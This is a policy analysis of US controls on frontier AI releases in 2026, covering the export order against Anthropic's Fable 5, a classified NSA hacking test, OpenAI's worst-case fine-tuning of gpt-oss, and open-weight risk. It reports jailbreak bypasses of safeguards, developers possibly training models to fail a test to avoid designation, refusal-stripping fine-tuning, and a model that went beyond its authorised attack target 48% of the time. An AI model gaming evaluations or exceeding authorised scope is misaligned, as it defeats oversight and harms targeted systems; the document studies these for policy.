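This argument from marginal risk works well for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It is weaker evidence about what a better bypass might have released, because a bypass that yields little harm still shows that the safeguards can be bypassed. Anthropic answers that it deliberately placed the outer barrier far from the dangerous abilities, so getting past it did not bring anyone near them. That is plausible, and CAISI apparently agreed that the safeguards were strong, but both the tests of other models and the account of CAISI's view come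 from Anthropic.

The UK's AI Security Institute has better evidence on the models' relative abilities. It tested GPT-5.5 on a 32-step corporate network attack that it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview succeeded more often, according to Michael Aaron Cody's essay *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). So Anthropic's model was probably ahead, but a generally available competitor could do some of the same work. Cody concludes that the order did little for national security and took a useful tool away from American defenders.

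Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. When a member asked about Jassy, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. Kessler also confirmed that there was no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter.

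That explains the procedure under section 744.22(b) but not what section 4817 requires. A review might also have improved the decision, because officials from other agencies could have asked whether competing models had the same abilities.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a shared scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale would rate how much a technique lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score low on what it adds to existing tools.

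### Was it retaliation?

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

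In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which called the government's record justifying those measures "slim". WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that the judge found them "illegal and baseless". But a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

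These rulings concern the Pentagon's measures, not the export order. They make a hostile motive easier to believe but do not establish one at Commerce. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and it did not impose them on GPT-5.5.

Other evidence suggests a real security concern. The warning came from Amazon, which has a large investment in Anthropic and little reason to help punish it. Commerce also lifted the controls quickly. On June 26, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at the government's request. This is probably the best evidence that officials were worried about hacking ability in general, although they made a request to OpenAI before its launch and threatened Anthropic with prosecution three days after its launch. Officials could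 have had a real security concern and still been more willing to coerce a company they disliked.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion used Fable 5 to build and run its platform and has employees in Canada. It argues that the order interfered with its contractual right to use the model and went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). In its complaint, Legion also cites an exemption for "informational materials", which Congress wrote into the emergency powers law behind most US sanctions to protect the free exchange of information. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

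Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling appears to have been reported since. The government can argue that the court has no order left to cancel. Courts sometimes hear such cases if the defendant could easily resume the conduct, and Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement, which would help Legion argue that this applies here. Unless a court rules, it will remain unsettled whether Commerce had the power to treat remote access as an export.

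Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18, in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the finding about military intelligence and for the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had tested all of them against the same standard. Kessler answered few of these questions in his testimony a month later.

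### Naming a model instead of describing it

Designating a model by name has advantages over setting a compute threshold. Officials can act within hours, a developer cannot avoid the restriction by training more efficiently, and nobody has to amend the threshold when an ability takes less compute to achieve. But a name covers only a model that officials already know about. A model distilled from Fable 5, or a successor to it, would have a different name. For future models, Commerce relied on Anthropic's promises.

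Some critics doubt that export controls can work on software. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such controls need physical chokepoints. Cody recalls that in the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann over the spread of email encryption software. In 1996, Cody says, the government moved most commercial encryption to Commerce Department controls because it could not stop published mathematics from spreading. The comparison fits open weights better than closed ones. The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled access to the model and could switch it off. A similar letter about Kimi K3 could not disable the copies people have already downloaded.

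Other developers learned little from the letters about when their own models might need a licence. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but saw some value in the precedent, since companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on technical parameters, using a classification it keeps for new technologies. Officials writing such a control would have to decide how good at hacking a model must be before it needs a licence.

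## The US government's classified test of hacking ability

On June 2, 2026, ten days before Commerce's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models hack, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers to show such models to the government before release.

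### The text of section 3

Three agencies share the work: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The order leaves the final "determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult other officials. The term could mean choosing a threshold or applying it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean both.

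A participating developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The government's access comes before the partners', so the public launch may be later still.

The order doesn't specify whether government access means a copy of the weights or an account on the developer's servers. It calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements while the government has access. But it sets no standard for how the developer protects its own copy, so designation alone doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

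Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. David Sacks, by then an adviser to the White House, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for this clause, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Sacks also secured the 30-day limit. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to a critic quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

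The clause limits only the powers that section 3 creates. Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have by law, so Commerce could use export controls against Anthropic without breaching the order. A developer who disagreed could not sue under the order, because section 5 also rules out any enforceable rights.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. An official told Axios that even if things were unclassified, that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, whom Axios interviewed for *Inside Trump's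 AI framework* (2026).

| | Executive order (published) | August framework (press reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No separate treatment | Excluded |
| Who is involved | NSA director decides, after consulting others | Various administration officials carry out the review |
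| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days, preferably with a nearly finished model |
| Protection during review | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |

The limits on employees seem to apply to the developer's own staff, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. If so, the framework would go further than the order's text by restricting a company's internal use of its best model for a month. Nolan's source also said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

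Because open-weight models are exempt, the review does not cover the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A voluntary scheme was unlikely to cover them anyway. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). American open-weight developers are also exempt, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. In August, officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

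The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to see the framework and its legal basis, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of them. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds, although the official's remark in August had implied that it was unclassified. The government pointed to a draft of the executive order from May for the legal basis, but withheld that draft too.

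### A threshold that developers cannot see

Secrecy makes a test harder to game. If the NSA published its questions, a developer who wanted to avoid designation could train a model to fail a few of them. Publishing a good hacking test might also give attackers working attacks. Public tests also become less useful as models reach the maximum score. The model OpenAI released in September scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The NSA can replace its questions without telling anyone.

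Developers cannot tell in advance whether a model will be covered, and a 30-day review can use up much of a company's lead over competitors. The order lets developers ask about unfinished models, but officials reportedly encouraged them to submit models close to launch. A company that follows this advice learns whether its model is covered after it has spent most of the money to develop it.

Late submission helps keep the threshold secret because a developer submits only one nearly finished model at a time. If it could estimate its models' scores and submit version after version, each yes or no would halve the range in which the threshold might lie. If scores ran from 0 to 100, five answers would narrow that range to about three points.

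Secrecy also makes the government's mistakes harder to find. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the critic quoted on LessWrong points out that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so the engineers best able to spot a faulty test may never see it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It proposes involving federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

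This would probably catch errors without exposing the test, though it wouldn't help a developer plan. For that, officials could keep the questions secret but publish a plain description of the threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help.

### A standard that moves with the field

The order calls for a threshold but does not tie it to the best models of the day, while the reported framework does so by covering only "state-of-the-art" capabilities. Suppose the best model scores 70 on the classified test this year and 95 next year, when a new model scores 80. A fixed threshold of 60 would cover the new model. If "state-of-the-art" means within ten points of the best score, the threshold would rise to 85 and the new model would not be covered, even though it is better at hacking than any model available a year earlier.

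This is reasonable for hacking in particular, because software makers can use the best models to find and repair flaws, so an ability that can breach most networks this year may breach far fewer next year. Nobody can protect people against a new pathogen as quickly. The order supports this defensive work by directing agencies to give hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to covered models where appropriate.

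A "state-of-the-art" test compares models with one another. It doesn't measure whether anyone has repaired vulnerable software, and many hospitals and utilities run old software for years. Comparing a model with other closed models is also the wrong way to decide whether its weights still need protection. If three companies have equally capable models and all keep the weights private, a thief who steals one set gets a model without safeguards, when models that capable were otherwise available only with them. Comparing the model with those anyone can download, as the EU's Code of Practice does, would avoid this problem.

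### Dangers outside the test

The order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon but wrote mediocre code would not reach the threshold. The framework reportedly refers to "national security risks", which is broad enough to include biology, but officials have not explained how they would measure anything except hacking.

Hacking was a natural place to start. Alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in April led to the order, and the NSA knows the subject well. A hacking test also gives a clear result, because the model either breaks into the target system or fails, whereas testing help with a biological weapon takes human trials or laboratory work. For general-purpose models, skill at hacking may also be a rough sign of other abilities, since the strongest models tend to be good at many things, but a hacking test is of little use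 for judging a specialised biological model.

A test of skill also doesn't measure a model's tendency to misuse that skill without being asked. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the target they were authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra is the better hacker, so the NSA's test would presumably rate it as more dangerous than Sol.

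That rating may still be the right one for decisions about weights. A thief can tell a stolen model what to attack and fine-tune it if it refuses, so the model's hacking ability matters more than how readily it attacks. That readiness matters a great deal for decisions about public release, but the order gives the NSA no mandate to measure it.

### How the government handled OpenAI's releases

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, at the government's request, the company instead released it to about 20 partners that day. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam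 Altman wrote in a memo to employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

On July 8, twelve days after the limited launch and before the framework existed, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light for a broad release. The list of records the government withheld includes 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify the partners the government had cleared for early access. Officials were therefore approving partners at least five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so.

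Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early users. By mid-July the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could have the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A limited set of organisations got it first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to paying customers within about a week. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that it was the company's first model to reach its own "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's 2025 framework had allowed further development at that level only with new security controls. Astra was more capable at hacking than GPT-5.6, yet it reached the public at least as fast. Without the NSA's threshold or results, outsiders cannot tell whether officials found Astra's safeguards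 better or had become more relaxed.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. The White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The British institute publishes some of the few outside measurements of how well these models hack, so the request could delay the evidence needed to check the classified results.

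### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement amounts to licensing, even though no single step created a licence. In June, Commerce showed that it could force a model off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request, and the broad launch followed the government's approval. Conner argues that a company that has watched this happen cannot treat the next request as optional. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, lists what the public still does not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

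Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order set up "de facto involuntary licensing", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute used almost the same words.

A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve private companies' releases and that participation is voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The order supports this, since it sets no penalty for developers who don't take part. Just Security adds that the president could not have created a mandatory scheme without a law authorizing it, and the order does not invoke one.

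OpenAI may not have complied out of fear alone. A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic had to withdraw its models. It may, for example, have been concerned about hacking or wanted to keep government contracts.

Even so, Conner's description seems to fit the practice better than the official one. The government's own records describe partners as "cleared", and Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news". The penalty for refusing comes from export control law, which section 3(c) does not change. But the scheme covers only a few closed developers, and nobody outside knows what would happen if one of them refused.

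An openly mandatory licence might serve developers better, because it would have published criteria and they could challenge decisions in court. Conner warns that under the present arrangement a president could secretly name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework.

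## Deciding whether weights can be published: OpenAI's gpt-oss

The US government's August framework leaves out open-weight models, so American developers still decide for themselves whether to publish weights. Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to estimate beforehand how dangerous the model could become if a hostile expert fine-tuned it, and how much risk publishing it would add, given what people can already get elsewhere. OpenAI tried to measure both in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss.

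### The marginal-risk test in US policy

The idea entered US policy on open weights through NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which President Biden had ordered in Executive Order 14110. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), explains that the agency assessed the risks specific to open weights and set aside those of AI in general. For instance, if a closed chatbot gives the same bad advice as an open one, the advice is no reason to restrict weights, but the difference counts if the closed chatbot's provider would have noticed the pattern of questions and shut the account.

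NTIA advised against restrictions in 2024 because it found too little evidence to justify them. It proposed that officials collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed benchmarks, and then act if necessary. According to FedScoop, a government technology news site, collecting evidence could include compulsory audits, and acting could include restricting access.

NTIA did not say how large a marginal risk would be too large. It acknowledged that even with a perfect forecast of a model's performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). NTIA was also judging open weights as a class, whereas a developer with one finished model needs to compare that model with those already available.

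### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker won't use the model as released. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release, the OpenAI team therefore attacked it themselves.

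The team imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train a finished one much further. The team first produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. It then used OpenAI's best internal methods to train versions to be as good as possible at biology or at hacking, and kept those weights private. It did not try to increase the model's ability to improve AI systems, which was still far below OpenAI's "High" level of danger.

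To interpret the results, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below "High". If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below "High" too. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent questions. The comparison with o3 mainly concerns absolute risk, so to estimate marginal risk, the team also compared gpt-oss's biology scores with those of three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

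### What the biology tests found

OpenAI used four tests of its own, most of them harmless in themselves, to measure skills needed to make a biological weapon.

| Test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that specialists rarely write down | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
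| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Work out what went wrong in protocols that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher than all of them |

The free-response test shows why refusals are a poor guide to a model's capabilities. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After fine-tuning, the model beat the experts on that test, but it still did worse than they did at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that.

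SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more automated tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included, so the true lead over the best open-weight model may have been smaller.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. This doesn't seem to have had much effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without cutting back on those datasets.

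### What the hacking tests found

The team tested hacking ability with puzzles from security competitions, in which the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text, and with five simulated networks, in which the attacker must chain many steps together. Fine-tuning raised the score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the simulated networks, all the models, including o3, scored 0% unless the team gave them hints.

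The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as mismanaging its time or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws at home, but would probably be noticed first on a live network.

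In the hacking tests, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with the Chinese models. The results therefore support the claim that gpt-oss was not very dangerous at hacking, but they don't measure how much it added to the models people could already download.

### The decision to publish

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological help available from open-weight models but would not significantly advance it. They write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. SecureBio, the evaluator METR and others gave feedback on the study, but OpenAI chose most of the tests, ran the fine-tuning and made the decision.

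That decision looks reasonable on the evidence. The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the Chinese models, which biased the study against publication by making gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The specialised training sets were fairly small and the tools simple, which favoured publication because a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model.

The study also could only estimate the worst case as of summer 2025. People who downloaded the weights can later apply training methods that nobody had then, or train the model on the answers of much stronger models. A developer that wants to plan for the worst case has to leave a margin for these later improvements, and nobody knows how large it should be.

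### Six releases of five points each

Suppose a test of dangerous biological skill runs from 0 to 100, the best published model scores 40, and specialists think a model becomes seriously useful to a terrorist at 60. Developers agree that a new release may add up to 5 points to the best published score. After n releases that each use the full allowance, the best published score is

40 + 5n

The fourth release reaches 60 and the sixth reaches 70. Together the six releases add 30 points and each passes the test, but a developer that went from 40 to 70 in one release would fail it.

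The example is plausible because SecureBio's tests put gpt-oss 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. Margins of error several points wide add to the problem, because a developer can truthfully report that a model is not clearly better than the last one. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any obvious jump, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

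An absolute limit would stop the series. In the example, developers would not publish any model that scored 60 or more after hostile fine-tuning, however little it exceeded the previous model's score. Developers could also compare each new model with a fixed score, such as the best published score on a given date. If that score were 40, the first release would pass and the second, at 50, would fail.

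### When an equal model is already public

Both remedies face the same objection. If another company has already published a model that scores 70, withholding an equal one protects nobody, because attackers will download the published one. Cody made much the same objection to the June order against Anthropic. Withholding also has a downside. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which also raises concerns about criminals, says open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user.

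The objection seems right for a model that really is equal, but equality is hard to establish. The models have to be equally good at the dangerous skill after fine-tuning, and OpenAI did not fine-tune its rivals' models. They also have to be equally easy to use. Of two models that both score 70, one may need a data-centre server while the other runs on a laptop. Publishing the laptop model would leave the best score unchanged but give the ability to far more people. The objection also doesn't apply to the first model published above the limit.

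Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, chosen by risk assessment. In October 2026 Moonshot took a more targeted approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. This addresses the danger without withholding the whole model, but it works only if people who buy computing time cannot train the skill back in. A test like OpenAI's would measure how much effort that retraining takes.

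### How far behind open-weight models are now

A developer repeating OpenAI's study today would need a new baseline. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

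The gap on the day of publication has gone up and down:

| Model | Weights published | Days behind closed models at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

Raschka notes that companies may have had private models this good even earlier. The size of the gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index in October, with only Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of it. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason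 for the difference is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

The gap is longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The hacking ability of open-weight models has changed far more than the gap has. In 2025, gpt-oss could not get through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, but GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on the Firefox browser, according to *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026).

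Ergo's score equals that of Claude Fable 5, which the Commerce Department kept from all foreigners in June. By this general measure, anyone can now download a model as capable as Fable 5. General scores don't measure hacking, which was what worried officials, but a downloadable model will probably match Fable 5 at hacking a few months later.

Keeping a closed model's weights secret gives defenders perhaps half a year to repair software before anyone can download a model that is equally good at hacking, which may not be enough. In October 2026 a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees it as the moment when the risks began to materialise, and expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

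### What export controls can still reach

By July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies opposed the ban in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software behind most of the internet. OpenAI signed a few days later, according to the think tank CEPA. Anthropic denied ever wanting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Anthropic and the signatories may agree on more than it seems, but Anthropic's condition requires someone to decide which capabilities are dangerous.

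A ban on use would do little about the dangers OpenAI tested for, because criminals and foreign governments could keep downloading the models even if law-abiding American companies stopped using them. A ban makes more sense as a response to other worries, such as hidden flaws in the models or dependence on a Chinese supplier. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) emphasises these worries. It finds that Chinese open-weight models are already common across the American economy, that much of this use is hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. Its first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which models organisations are running.

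Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. A government with power over the developer could require a licence before publication. US law does not currently require one. US export controls have exempted published weights, and Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, say the US has no legal tools for regulating them.

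Once weights are published, hardware is the most promising target for controls. The largest models need data-centre chips to run, and their successors need many more to train, so chip controls can slow both large-scale use and the next release. They do little about small models, which run on ordinary computers. The US government also has no licensing power over a Chinese company that publishes weights trained on Chinese chips.

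### Are weights protected speech?

A US law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway.

The closest precedents concern software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online without an export licence. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because a training program produces them, not a person, and nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. On this view, they are more like a machine part than a text. A developer could answer that researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and that the field shares its results by publishing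 them.

If courts treated weights as speech, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, meaning the government blocks a publication in advance instead of punishing harm afterwards. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge. A private letter like the one Anthropic received, with no published standard or deadline, would probably fail such a test if it stopped a developer from publishing.

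The government could more easily argue that it was regulating what weights do rather than what they express. Even then, it would have to show that the restriction reduces a real harm. Marginal risk would then become a legal question, because a developer could argue in court that an equivalent model was already free to download.

### Countries that build on open models

Outside the United States and China, the main attraction of open weights is that no foreign government can cut off access to them. Lawfare recounts that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised borderless access, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana promised frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". Developers cannot train a model overnight, so the order can have affected little besides the timing and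 advertising of these releases, but the advertising shows what the developers thought customers feared.

Open weights also create dependence. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) describes Chinese companies giving weights away, selling products around them and profiting from the dependence, a strategy the paper compares to Huawei's in telecommunications. Countries come to rely on future releases, which no licence guarantees. By late July, China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring publication, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In October, China announced draft export controls. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats them as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights, and considers what this would mean for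 countries that want control over their own AI. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable.

Rio would keep the model it has but fall further behind with each closed release. The immediate loss would be modest as long as American companies kept publishing. By Raschka's measure, without Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026 would have been Ergo, and the gap would have been about six months instead of three.

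If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the marginal-risk test would also change for everyone else. American developers can now point to an equal or better Chinese model when they publish their own. Without new Chinese releases, the best published score would rise only when an American or European company raised it, and that company could no longer argue that the ability was already public.

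## Biological models and the data they are trained on

Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences, and they predict what a sequence does or write new ones. They are a different kind of AI from gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested for the advice it might give someone trying to make a biological weapon. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) defines biological models broadly, as models that have learned from large amounts of biological data or can usefully manipulate it.

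Many biological models work much like a chatbot. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, and a DNA model can learn by predicting the next one, as a language model predicts the next fragment of a word. Protein models do something similar with amino acids. A trained model can estimate which mutations in a gene probably cause disease, or propose a protein that binds to a chosen target and might be developed into a drug.

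The same skills could help someone alter a virus. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that chatbots mostly lower the skill needed for misuse, while some biological tools could advance the science itself and make deadlier attacks possible. Researchers have already used DNA models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses worked in the laboratory (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Nobody has published a study in which a new human pathogen was designed with AI and then built as a working organism.

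### Why compute thresholds fit badly

Biological models are small compared with the language models that regulators had in mind. The figures below for ESM2 and xTrimoPGLM come from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The figure for Evo 2 comes from applying the standard formula to the model's 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion nucleotides.

| Model | Developer | Training compute | Compared with 10^26 |
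|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B (proteins) | Meta | 10^22 or more | About a ten-thousandth |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | Tsinghua University and BioMap | 6 × 10^23 | Less than a hundredth |
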